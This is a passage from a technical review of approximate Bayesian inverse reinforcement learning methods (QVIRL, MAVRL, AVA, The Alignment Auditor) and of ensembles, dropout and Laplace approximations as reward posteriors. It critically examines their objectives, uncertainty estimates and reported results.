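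The order affects what the fitted distribution means. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) compares the two objectives for regression. The Bayesian objective scores each candidate function separately, so a distribution loses score for every bad candidate it includes. The "predictively oriented" objective scores only the averaged prediction, so one candidate's errors can cancel another's. QVIRL's loss has the second form.

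The difference can be large. Suppose a demonstrator chooses many times between two actions that both end the episode, so each Q-value equals that action's reward. Both rewards have a standard normal prior, β is 1, and the demonstrator picks the first action 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward difference of 1. The exact posterior variance of the reward difference starts at 2 and falls to about 0.005 after a thousand choices.

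QVIRL can reproduce the 73.1% either with a difference of exactly 1 and no uncertainty, or with a larger mean difference and a wide spread, which pulls the averaged probability back down. The likelihood term is the same in both cases, so the solution depends on the KL term, which favours a spread close to the prior's. With unlimited data, the best solution has a mean difference of 1.21 and a variance of 1.53, so the learner would remain unsure which action is better however many times it observed the same choice.

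This would be hard to notice in small data sets, where the exact posterior is also wide. Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL came much closer to MCMC samples than AVRIL did on 8 × 8 grids, but they used only 25 demonstrated steps per grid.

The predictive form helps when the model of the demonstrator is wrong, as the Boltzmann model usually is for people. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) explains that Bayesian predictions are then not optimal, and that averaging over several parameter values generally predicts better. Lau and colleagues report better-calibrated predictions for misspecified models, and *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors* (2019) reports a similar benefit from fitting the predictions directly. QVIRL may therefore predict actions better than a method that maximises the true ELBO, but the spread of its rewards is harder to interpret because it doesn't have to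 shrink as evidence accumulates.

### Why expert data are not enough

On a grid, the KL term compares the reward distribution with the prior over all state-action pairs at once. In a continuous space, the prior is a Gaussian process over reward functions, and no computer can check every point. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) gives the KL divergence between two distributions over functions as the supremum of the divergences over all finite sets of points. Any batch of points can therefore only underestimate it, and the KL term does not penalize the network's predictions in regions that no batch covers.

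This would not matter for an exact posterior. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the exact posterior's divergence from the prior can be computed at the observed points alone, because the posterior everywhere else follows from the prior and the values at those points. A neural network's output elsewhere depends on its weights instead. So if QVIRL trains only on expert steps, it has the same problem as AVRIL's encoder, which is that nothing makes it uncertain in states the expert never visited.

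Bajgar and colleagues therefore add auxiliary transitions to each batch. These are steps not taken by the expert, and they need no reward labels. They can come from the current apprentice policy, an existing data set, or random sampling if the learner has access to a simulator. The KL term is computed on both kinds of transition, and the likelihood only on the expert's.

One training step goes as follows.

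1. Draw a batch of expert transitions and a batch of auxiliary transitions.
2. Run the network on all actions in each state and its successor, and use the kernel to get the covariances.
3. Calculate the averaged probability of each expert action.
4. Apply Clark's method to the successor states and work out the joint distribution of the rewards.
5. Compute the KL divergence of these rewards from the prior, add the negative log-likelihood, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

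The auxiliary transitions also provide evidence about actions the expert did not take. With expert steps alone, QVIRL has much the same loophole as AVRIL, because it can give every recorded action an unremarkable reward and push down the Q-values of all other actions. In the three-cell corridor, this solution implies a reward of −1.71 for stepping left from the middle, where the true reward is 0. An expert who always steps right never produces that transition, so the loss does not include its reward. Adding a single auxiliary step to the left includes this reward in the KL term, which then penalizes the solution.

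Bajgar and colleagues recommend using auxiliary data as standard and include some expert-only results mainly to compare QVIRL fairly with earlier methods. This limits QVIRL's use on the hospital records that AVRIL was designed for, where the extra transitions would have to come from existing records of other treatment decisions.

### A weight on the prior

In their criticism of AVRIL, Bajgar and colleagues emphasise how sensitive its posterior variance is to the consistency weight λ, and they write that QVIRL "has no such hyperparameter". This is true on a grid, where Bayes' rule determines how much the prior counts. It isn't true in continuous spaces. There, the loss for a batch is

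(κ / |B|) KL( q(R_B) ‖ p(R_B) ) − Σ log p(a|s)

where B contains all the transitions in the batch and the sum runs over the expert's steps. The weight κ is another number that the user has to choose. (Bajgar and colleagues call it λ too, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the continuous version introduces it.)

QVIRL doesn't need a weight like AVRIL's λ to keep its rewards consistent with its Q-values, because it calculates one from the other, and they agree up to the approximations. Its own weight, κ, controls how strongly the prior counts relative to the demonstrations. A high κ pushes the rewards towards the prior, whereas a high λ makes AVRIL's distribution collapse.

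But κ still affects the width of every credible interval, and no fixed value is right for data sets of all sizes. The batch loss doesn't depend on the total number of demonstrations. If the learner receives four times as many, the balance between a typical batch and the prior stays the same, whereas under Bayes' rule the data would count four times as much. To match Bayes' rule, the user would have to reduce κ in proportion.

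Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as robust to the relative weight of the two terms, but their sensitivity experiment varies the rationality coefficient β. They trained QVIRL on demonstrations from gridworld experts ranging from random to optimal, using both correct and incorrect values of β. When demonstrations were few, QVIRL predicted the expert's best action most accurately with β set below the expert's true value. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

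### Lunar Lander and Highway

The control experiments compare QVIRL with behavioural cloning, AVRIL and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single Q-function. Garg and colleagues show that when IQ-Learn has only recorded data, its objective reduces to the log-probability of the expert's actions and a squared penalty on the implied rewards. In that setting, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with almost the same penalty that AVRIL adds. Bajgar and colleagues also included an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks to check whether training several copies would provide the same benefits as QVIRL.

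The first task was Lunar Lander, where the learner sees eight numbers that describe the spacecraft and chooses among four engine commands. The second was Highway, a driving simulation in which a car has to go fast without hitting anything. There, the learner sees the positions and speeds of the car and its four nearest neighbours. In both tasks, the expert was a trained reinforcement-learning agent that chose its actions with Boltzmann noise.

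QVIRL reached roughly the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less over ten runs. The other methods' average performance caught up with 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. After one demonstration, QVIRL also assigned high probability to the expert's actions in held-out trajectories. The other methods overfitted at first but became competitive with more data.

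These results suggest that a distribution over Q-values helps most when data are scarce, as we would expect. However, QVIRL also had some useful information about the task. It used the same β that had generated the demonstrations, and the standard deviation of its reward prior started at 50 for Lunar Lander and 1 for Highway, to roughly match the size of the true rewards. Training then adjusted this standard deviation together with the network, so the prior depended partly on the data.

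Active learning in Lunar Lander tests the uncertainty more directly. QVIRL began with one expert trajectory and repeatedly chose a starting state from 100 candidates, from which the expert then demonstrated ten steps. Bajgar and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the state. One picks the state expected to reveal most about the reward, and the other is meant to reduce the risk that the apprentice does much worse than it could. Both led to substantially better policies than random choice, so QVIRL's uncertainty must contain information about where the apprentice lacks knowledge. However, uncertainty estimates can rank states usefully even if their intervals are the wrong width, and Bajgar and colleagues did not compare QVIRL with a source of uncertainty that takes less compute, such as an ensemble.

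### Pong and Space Invaders

For the Atari games, QVIRL's network begins with convolutional layers that process four stacked screen images, and all the layers train together. Each method received 20 expert trajectories per game, as in the original IQ-Learn experiments. Training QVIRL took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card. The table shows the average game score and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in five held-out trajectories, with standard errors.

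| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

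The scores show that QVIRL can learn from images, but they don't show an advantage over simpler methods. In Pong, behavioural cloning and every other method except AVRIL come close to the maximum score of 21. In Space Invaders, QVIRL is 39 points behind IQ-Learn and 104 ahead of behavioural cloning, and neither gap is clearly larger than the noise.

QVIRL's lead looks much more impressive in log-likelihood, but Bajgar and colleagues note that they calculated QVIRL's figures with the averaged probability and the other methods' with the ordinary Boltzmann or classifier probability. Averaging over a model's uncertainty reduces the penalty when its mean estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the estimated Q-value of the expert's action is 15 below that of the only alternative, with β = 1. A point estimate then gives a log-likelihood of about −15. If the model has the same mean but a standard deviation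 of 15 for the difference, the averaged formula gives −1.95.

This protection is a real benefit of representing uncertainty. But the table doesn't show whether QVIRL's average Q-values are any better than IQ-Learn's, or whether its uncertainty is larger in the right places. A fairer test would also soften the other methods' predictions, for example by temperature scaling, which divides their logits by a constant fitted on separate data. Lu and colleagues compared their own classifier against temperature scaling.

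The absolute scores are also poor. In their standard versions, both games have six actions, so random guessing would score −1.79 per action. If the table reports averages per action, as the size of the numbers suggests, every method did worse than that. No method could have predicted every action, because the expert chose its actions with some randomness and the choice hardly matters in many frames of Pong. But a well-calibrated model would have reflected this unpredictability by giving the actions similar probabilities. QVIRL's predictions are still overconfident, though less so than those of the other methods in the table.

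### The first from raw pixels?

Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels. Brown and Niekum had already described their 2019 method as the first deep Bayesian IRL algorithm to scale to visual observations. In 2020, its successor, Bayesian REX, inferred reward posteriors from the frames of five Atari games. The QVIRL paper does not cite Bayesian REX.

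Unlike that earlier work, QVIRL learns from the expert's choices alone, without a ranking, and trains the whole network on a single objective instead of fitting only the last layer on frozen features. A more accurate claim would be that QVIRL is the first to learn a reward distribution from pixels and unranked demonstrations with no separate feature training.

Even then, people supplied some of the visual knowledge. The reward prior needs a measure of how similar two screens are so that it can treat similar situations alike. Bajgar and colleagues built this measure by hand from comparisons of image patches, movement between frames, coarse layout and individual pixels, and chose the weights separately for each game. They also described by hand what each action does, such as moving left or firing.

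They tested the Atari version only on scores and action predictions, so they did not check the reward distribution itself. Brown and colleagues did at least use their Atari posteriors to compare policies, as in the Beam Rider test.

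## How is variational inference extended to ratings, comparisons and language-model feedback?

QVIRL learns only from an expert's actions, but people can also show what they want by picking the better of two attempts, scoring an attempt or pressing a stop button. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward distribution to all of these signals. The method, Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning, keeps AVRIL's two networks and gives each kind of feedback its own likelihood.

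### One reward function, several likelihoods

As in AVRIL, an encoder q_φ takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over their reward. The inference is "amortised" because it uses one network for all state-action pairs instead of fitting a separate distribution to each. The encoder does not take feedback as input, so a new rating changes its output only after further training.

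A second network, Q_θ, outputs Q-values. Training maximises

J(φ,θ) = Σ_m mean over y in D_m of E_q[log p_m(y | R, Q_θ)] − κ KL(q_φ(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ × mean of log q_φ(δ)

Here m runs over the kinds of feedback, y is one piece of feedback from data set D_m, and the prior p is a standard normal. The last term is AVRIL's consistency term, which ties the encoder to the rewards δ that the Q-network implies. The weight κ sets how strongly the prior counts. (Baur and colleagues write λ_TD for λ and λ_KL for κ.)

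For comparisons, the likelihood is the same preference likelihood as in T-REX, with each return R(τ) computed from sampled rewards. For demonstrations, it is AVRIL's Boltzmann likelihood, computed from the Q-network.

For ratings from 1 to K, the method uses the ordered logit model. It assumes that a rater perceives the return with some noise and reports which of K intervals it falls into. With cutpoints ψ_k between the intervals and F(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

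p(y = k | R) = F(ψ_k − R(τ)) − F(ψ_{k−1} − R(τ))

On a three-point scale with cutpoints at −1 and 1, a trajectory with a return of 1.5 gets the top rating with probability 0.62, the middle one with probability 0.30 and the bottom one with probability 0.08.

The model for stops assumes that a supervisor loses patience as mistakes add up. Write Δ_i for the Q-value lost at step i by not taking the best action. The chance of a stop at step t, if none has happened yet, is

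h_t = 1 − exp(−η Σ_{i≤t} ρ^(t−i) Δ_i)

where η is the supervisor's strictness and ρ determines how quickly old mistakes fade. The likelihood of a stop at step t is h_t times the probability of no earlier stop. Suppose η = ρ = 0.5 and the agent makes a single mistake, which costs 2, at the second step. The supervisor then stops it at once with probability 0.63 and one step later with probability 0.14. A trajectory that nobody stops is also evidence, because it suggests that no serious mistake occurred.

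The conference abstract of *MAVRL* also lists rankings, but the paper gives no likelihood for them and notes only that one could be derived in the same way. A natural choice would be the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as choosing the best trajectory first, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For 12 trajectories, the likelihood is a product of 11 probabilities, which avoids the double counting in Bayesian REX's 66 pairs.

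### Noise models in place of weights

The usual way to combine feedback is to add up several losses, which requires choosing a weight for each. Another is to train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and combine the models afterwards, as in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). The models' rewards may then be on different scales.

When all feedback sources share a reward function, Bayes' rule determines how to weight them. If the sources are independent given the reward, their joint likelihood is the product of their individual likelihoods, and its logarithm is a sum of log-probabilities. The influence of each piece of feedback then follows from how noisy its source is.

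Someone still has to specify how noisy each source is. Suppose a demonstrator picks one of two actions, and we compare the hypothesis that this action is better by 1 with the hypothesis that it is worse by 1. At β = 10, the choice favours the first hypothesis by 22,000 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by only 1.1 to 1. A wrong β can therefore distort the result as badly as a wrong loss weight. Unlike a loss weight, β has a meaning outside the algorithm, so one could estimate it, for example by asking people the same question twice.

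The printed objective also departs from Bayes' rule by averaging the log-likelihoods within each data set instead of adding them. With 1,000 comparisons and 10 ratings, this gives each rating 100 times as much weight relative to a comparison as Bayes' rule would. Collecting more comparisons doesn't increase their total weight relative to the ratings or the prior. Baur and colleagues' tuning procedure includes an optional "importance weighting", which may change this.

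κ and λ also need tuning. Baur and colleagues searched for values of both between 0.001 and 2, separately for each environment and combination of feedback. In one set of experiments, they scored each setting by the apprentice's return under the true reward, which a real user wouldn't know.

The independence assumption can also fail. If a demonstration and a rating each favour one reward over another by 9 to 1, treating them as independent gives combined odds of 81 to 1. But if one person gave both and wrongly believes a route is safe, both may reflect the same mistake, in which case the odds should stay near 9 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that comparisons are often collected adaptively and from annotators who differ, so sound inference has to allow for dependence as well as wrong models.

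### Does combining feedback help?

Baur and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds and on Acrobot, CartPole and Lunar Lander. They simulated all the feedback from the true reward and gave the learner the correct noise parameters. They then trained a policy on each inferred reward and scored the policy on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward.

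The table shows the gridworld scores under two ways of budgeting feedback. With separate budgets, each kind of feedback has a fixed allowance, and the combined learner receives all four. With a shared budget, every learner receives 64 pieces of feedback in total.

| Gridworld and budget | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, separate | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
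| Cliff, shared | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 61.9 |
| Sparse, separate | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Sparse, shared | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 52.9 |
| Trap, separate | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Trap, shared | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |

The combined learner does best in every environment when each type of feedback has its own budget, but it also has more data. With a shared budget, its advantage disappears, and in the trap gridworld it does much worse than comparisons alone. Some pairs still do well, such as demonstrations with ratings, which score 99.1 in the cliff gridworld and 88.2 in the sparse one. Standard errors reach about 12 points, so only the larger gaps are informative. So it's worth using every type of feedback one already has, but these results give no reason to split a fixed budget among all four.

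The control tasks add little to this. With a shared budget, every combination of feedback scores above 97 in Acrobot and CartPole. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone score 115.7 and all four kinds of feedback together score 112.4.

For the gridworlds, the team also measured the EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards, which is zero when two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling or a constant. In the trap gridworld with a shared budget, the combined learner's reward has the lowest distance of all 11 combinations, 0.478, even though its policy scores only 46.3. This can happen when a reward function is mostly right but wrong in the few places that determine the policy.

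Another experiment, using separate budgets, gave the learner false assumptions about one source at a time. When the faulty source was comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its score in every gridworld, while a learner with only the faulty source often lost most of its score. Faulty demonstrations did much more damage, leaving the combined learner with 38%, 50% and 77% of its score. The demonstrator acted almost at random (β = 0.1), while the learner assumed near-perfect choices (β = 10). The method cannot detect that a source is unreliable, because β stays fixed during training.

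Finally, the team changed the environments by adding random actions, altering the lengths of Acrobot's links or increasing Lunar Lander's gravity and wind. They then trained new policies in the changed environments using the previously learned rewards. Performance generally fell more slowly with rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback than with rewards learned from one kind or with behavioural cloning.

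### How wide is MAVRL's distribution?

All of those results concern task performance. Baur and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with maps of the encoder's variance in the gridworlds. Demonstrations leave the variance low along the expert's path and high elsewhere, while comparisons cover more of the grid. These patterns are plausible, but the team did not test whether credible intervals contain the true reward as often as they should. They list using the uncertainty to choose new feedback as future work.

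The uncertainty should be better than AVRIL's in one respect, because the likelihoods of comparisons and ratings contain sampled rewards, which lets the data directly limit the distribution's width. For example, if a person prefers a single step with a mean reward of 1 to one with a mean reward of 0, the expected log-likelihood at β = 1 is −0.31 if both rewards are certain and −0.49 if each has a variance of 1. Training therefore narrows the distribution when the evidence justifies it. Demonstrations and stops act only through the Q-network, as in AVRIL, and don't limit the width in this way.

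The encoder still treats the rewards of different state-action pairs as independent, which suits comparisons poorly. Suppose many comparisons show that one reward is higher than another by 1, with an error variance of 0.1. Both rewards could still be higher or lower by the same amount. With standard normal priors and a Gaussian error, the exact posterior variance of each reward is 0.52, but the best approximation without correlations gives 0.09.

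The tuned weights also affect the variance. With these weights, the variance calculation for AVRIL gives 1 − λ/κ for demonstrations alone and an implied reward of 0, if both terms average over the same steps. When λ exceeds κ, the encoder collapses to a point estimate, and adding comparisons or ratings pushes the variance down further. A setting drawn at random from the search range has λ above κ half the time. A search for the highest return may still select such a setting, because the mean reward alone can produce a good policy.

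The variance also excludes differences between training runs. According to the *MAVRL* page on PyPI, which hosts the code, retraining with the same settings on different hardware can lead to a different solution. The code includes an MCMC baseline for the gridworlds, so it should be feasible to compare the widths of the two distributions directly.

### Tokens as actions

Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA) applies AVRIL to language models. Cai, Yuan, Shi and Lin presented it in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). If the text so far is "The cat" and the next token is "sat", the next state is "The cat sat". A demonstration is a complete text.

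Reward models for language usually give a single score to a finished response. AVA assigns a reward distribution to every partial text, so it can in principle represent which words made a response better or worse. One Transformer feeds two output layers, one that gives a Q-value for each vocabulary token and one that gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each position. The model multiplies these outputs by weights from its attention mechanism.

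The version for demonstrations, AVA-d, uses AVRIL's objective and sums it over tokens. The version for preferences, AVA-p, takes pairs of a chosen text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ and maximises

Σ [ β log π(next token of y⁺) − β log π(next token of y⁻) − KL(q_φ ‖ p) + λ log q_φ(δ) ]

where π is the language model's policy. A further term pushes the mean reward at the last position of the chosen text above that of the rejected one.

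The minus sign on the rejected-text term comes from an approximation that AVRIL doesn't have. The derivation gives log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected data, but the objective uses −log p. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises log(1 − p) by 0.009 and −log p by 2.3. Using −log p therefore keeps rewarding the model for making rejected texts less likely long after the derived bound has levelled off.

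AVRIL's approximation of using a single recorded successor does no harm here, because adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. AVA keeps the other approximations: it has one set of Q-values, its likelihood contains no sampled reward, and it subtracts the KL divergence at every token. The preference terms use only the policy and the mean reward, so λ still largely determines the standard deviation.

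The intermediate rewards are also hard to interpret. By default, AVA derives its Q-values from a pre-trained language model, essentially as log-probabilities of tokens. At γ = 0.9, a token with probability 0.9 followed by one with probability 0.1 has an implied reward of log 0.9 − 0.9 log 0.1 = 1.97. If the order is reversed, the first token's implied reward is −2.21. Before training, these rewards mostly reflect how predictable the text is, which has little to do with whether people like it.

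### Reward accuracy and win rates

Cai and colleagues trained small reward models on three preference data sets, covering harmless responses, helpful responses and summaries. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the chosen text a higher reward than the rejected one. The baselines are an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and Preference Transformer, which also assigns intermediate rewards but learns no distribution. The row "without IRL terms" shows results for AVA-p without its prior and consistency terms.

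| Objective | Harmless, GPT-2 | Helpful, GPT-2 | Summaries, GPT-2 | Harmless, BART | Helpful, BART | Summaries, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.02 | 69.39 | 59.27 | 68.96 | 67.56 | 59.27 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.26 | 71.37 | 59.31 | 71.32 | 72.37 | 56.91 |
| AVA-p | 70.27 | 72.37 | 61.79 | 72.30 | 74.84 | 64.31 |
| AVA-p without IRL terms | 69.48 | 68.87 | 58.96 | 67.46 | 65.38 | 58.46 |
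| AVA-d | 70.54 | 69.75 | 62.06 | 70.36 | 69.15 | 59.00 |

AVA-p beats both baselines in every column, outscoring the better one by 0.01 to 5.04 points. Removing the IRL terms lowers its accuracy every time, so the terms seem to help. According to the paper's checklist, the team reported no measures of variation and ran no significance tests, so the smaller gaps can't be interpreted.

The results for AVA-d need more caution. It has the highest accuracy in two columns, although it is trained without rejected texts. Its figures match those of another variant, AVA-p without the negative term, to two decimal places in five of six columns. That variant does use rejected texts, in the term that compares mean rewards. Two different training objectives are unlikely to produce such similar figures, so one row may contain copying errors.

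The gains mostly disappear when the reward models are used to train a larger language model, Llama-2-7b-chat. Against a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry reward, AVA-p's policy won 9.2% of comparisons on harmlessness, lost 9.1% and tied the rest. On helpfulness it won 1.8% and lost 1.0%, and on summaries it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%. Cai and colleagues also used AVA to train the language model directly, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage, but acknowledge that it improved little on Direct Preference Optimization, the standard method of that kind.

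The experiments did not test the uncertainty. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, so the standard deviations do not affect the policy at that stage. The results show that AVRIL's extra terms can help train a reward model, but not whether its reward distribution is correct.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a simpler model and emphasise its uncertainty more. They treat a whole response as one action, so there are no later steps to plan for. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen encoder. For each prompt, they pair a response from a fine-tuned model with one from the original model and assume the fine-tuned model's objective favours its own response. This gives the same logistic regression as Bayesian REX, but they fit a Gaussian with independent weights instead of running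 MCMC. Because the likelihood depends directly on the reward weights, the variational objective is a true ELBO.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a language model to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known true reward. They then inferred the reward from the model's responses in several rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They take a shrinking posterior as evidence that ambiguity is falling, and an expanding one as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model.

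Shrinkage is weak evidence of this, however, because the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the weights. At the optimum, new data can never widen the fitted Gaussian, even if they contradict the old data. Conflicting data can even make it narrower than consistent data would. For a single weight with a standard normal prior and 100 pairs whose features differ by 1, the fitted variance is about 0.23 if all the pairs agree. If they split evenly, it is about 0.04, because the data then constrain the weight to be close to zero.

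Bou and colleagues also trained the original model on the mean of the inferred reward. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, which supports the inferred mean but doesn't test whether the spread around it is right. They describe the inferred objective as well calibrated and report that its uncertainty can be used to detect unfamiliar prompts. MAVRL and AVA lack checks of this kind. But even if the predicted preferences are well calibrated, the posterior over the weights could still be wrong, because different distributions over the weights can predict the same preferences.

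## Can ensembles, dropout or Laplace approximations stand in for the posterior?

The Gaussian in *The Alignment Auditor* covers only the weights on a fixed set of features. A reward network that learns its own features can have thousands or millions of weights, and people usually estimate its uncertainty with a simple addition to ordinary training. They train several copies, switch off random parts of one copy, or measure how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights.

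A reward function with a single weight w is enough to show how these substitutes differ. Suppose the prior on w is N(0,1) and a person prefers, of two trajectories, the one whose feature sum is higher by 2. At β = 1 the likelihood is 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), and the exact posterior has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80. After 100 such comparisons, all with the same outcome, the mean is 2.39 and the standard deviation is 0.46.

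### Several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately.

1. Give each network different random starting weights and, often, a different sample of the training pairs.
2. Train each one on the preference loss until it stops improving.
3. Run a trajectory through all the networks and treat their predicted returns as samples from the posterior.

The ensemble fails completely on the one-weight reward. If the loss includes the prior as a penalty on large weights, it has a single minimum, at 0.52. Every network trained on that one comparison ends there wherever it started, so the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.

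The loss of a deep network has many minima, so the copies end up in different places. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) interprets them as an approximate posterior with one point at each local posterior peak that training found. But nothing ensures that the ensemble reaches those peaks in proportion to their posterior probability. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove that a network reaches each minimum with a probability equal to the share of starting points from which training leads there. If two minima attract equal shares, about half the networks end at each, even if one has nine times the posterior probability of the other.

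They conclude that the procedure isn't Bayesian in the usual sense, but they found it hard to improve on. They added noise and a pull towards the prior so that the networks would eventually sample from the posterior, but this did not consistently improve results on real data sets. They think this is because a handful of networks can't represent a huge number of minima in the right proportions. In a test with 2,000 minima and 20 networks, 16 of the networks were each the only one in their minimum.

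The spread of an ensemble is exactly right in one case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyses a linear model that has more weights than data points and fits its targets perfectly. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain, so the ensemble members differ only in the other directions, where they keep their random starting values. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior and the targets contain no noise, the variance across members equals the posterior variance.

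In practice, people choose starting weights to make training stable. Suppose a reward has two features and the recorded trajectories never differ in the second. If the prior on the second feature's weight has a standard deviation of 1 but the networks start with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble understates the uncertainty in that weight tenfold, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct this. Young also proves that an ensemble of predictors trained across many data sets can come to agree completely while real uncertainty remains.

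*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) takes the opposite view. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data, so even if the paper is right, an ensemble would not give users the posterior implied by the comparisons and a reward prior they chose themselves.

### Random masks

Dropout sets randomly chosen weights or units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this when the trained reward network makes predictions.

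1. Draw a random mask for each training pair and apply it to every frame of both trajectories.
2. Train the network on the preference loss, with a new mask each time.
3. To predict a return, draw a mask, keep it fixed for the whole trajectory and add up the rewards.
4. Repeat with new masks and treat the results as posterior samples.

The dropout mask has to stay fixed within a comparison because it represents one hypothesis about the reward. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) derives both dropout and ensembles from variational inference. For dropout, each weight subject to masking is either zero or its trained value in the approximating distribution, so the approximation can be accurate only if the posterior has roughly that shape.

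In the one-weight example, the exact posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, but the spread from dropout grows. With a dropout probability of 0.5, the usual implementation doubles the weights that survive, which keeps the average unchanged. Training on the single comparison, with the prior as a penalty, gives a weight of 0.37. Dropout then sets this weight to either 0 or 0.74, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.37. After 100 comparisons, both have more than tripled, to 1.26.

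With many features, the effects of the dropout masks partly average out, but the spread still depends on the dropout probability and the trained weights rather than directly on the amount of evidence. Brown and colleagues say dropout may not measure the uncertainty they want, partly because the spread does not narrow as evidence grows.

Masks on the last layer also can't reverse the sign of a weight. If all 64 features add to a policy's predicted return, no mask can make that return negative, even when the evidence for some of the weights is weak. An exact posterior would include rewards in which those poorly determined weights are negative.

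### A Gaussian from the curvature

The Laplace approximation trains only one network and fits a Gaussian around the result.

1. Train to the weights with the highest posterior probability, using the prior as a penalty.
2. Compute the second derivatives of the loss at that point. They show how quickly the fit gets worse in each direction.
3. Centre a Gaussian on the trained weights and use the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives as its covariance.
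4. Draw as many sets of weights as needed.

In the one-weight example, the posterior peaks at 0.52, where the model gives the observed preference a probability of 0.74. The curvature there is 1 from the prior plus 2² × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.77 from the comparison. The Laplace approximation therefore has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1/√1.77 = 0.75, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 for the exact posterior.

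The error arises because the exact posterior is skewed to the right, since one comparison is stronger evidence against negative weights than against large positive ones. Laplace puts 5% of the probability above 1.76, while the exact posterior puts about 8% there. This matters for a policy whose return falls as w rises, because its worst cases lie in that tail. After 100 comparisons, Laplace gives a mean of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 0.43, fairly close to the exact values of 2.39 and 0.46.

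The Laplace approximation works well here because the posterior has only one peak. The posterior also has a single peak for any reward that is linear in fixed features, if the prior is Gaussian and the data are Bradley–Terry comparisons. In a deep network, the approximation describes the posterior around one peak and leaves out the others. It can also be inaccurate near that peak, if the loss quickly departs from the quadratic defined by its second derivatives.

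The size of the matrix is another limit. A network with 5,000 weights needs 25 million second derivatives, and one with a million weights needs a trillion. Large networks therefore require a simplified matrix or a Gaussian over only some of the weights.

### Five networks and fifty masks on Atari

In an appendix to the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues compared their MCMC samples with an ensemble and with dropout. The ensemble was five T-REX networks trained from different starting weights on different snippets. For dropout, they trained one network on full trajectories and drew 50 masks for its last layer, with a dropout probability of 0.5. Neither method used the self-supervised tasks that shaped Bayesian REX's features, so the methods differ in their features as well as their source of uncertainty.

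The first test was of control, and the table shows average scores over 30 games for policies trained on each learned reward. The appendix labels the scores in the Bayesian REX column MAP, but the paper's main text attributes them to the posterior mean reward. The other Bayesian REX policy scored only 135 in Enduro, well below the ensemble and close to dropout.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
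|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

Dropout scores highest in Beam Rider, and its lead of about 1,700 points is larger than the variation between episodes would normally produce in a 30-episode average. It does much worse than Bayesian REX in the other four games. The ensemble roughly matches Bayesian REX in two games and scores well below it in the other three. Both dropout and the ensemble score zero in Seaquest.

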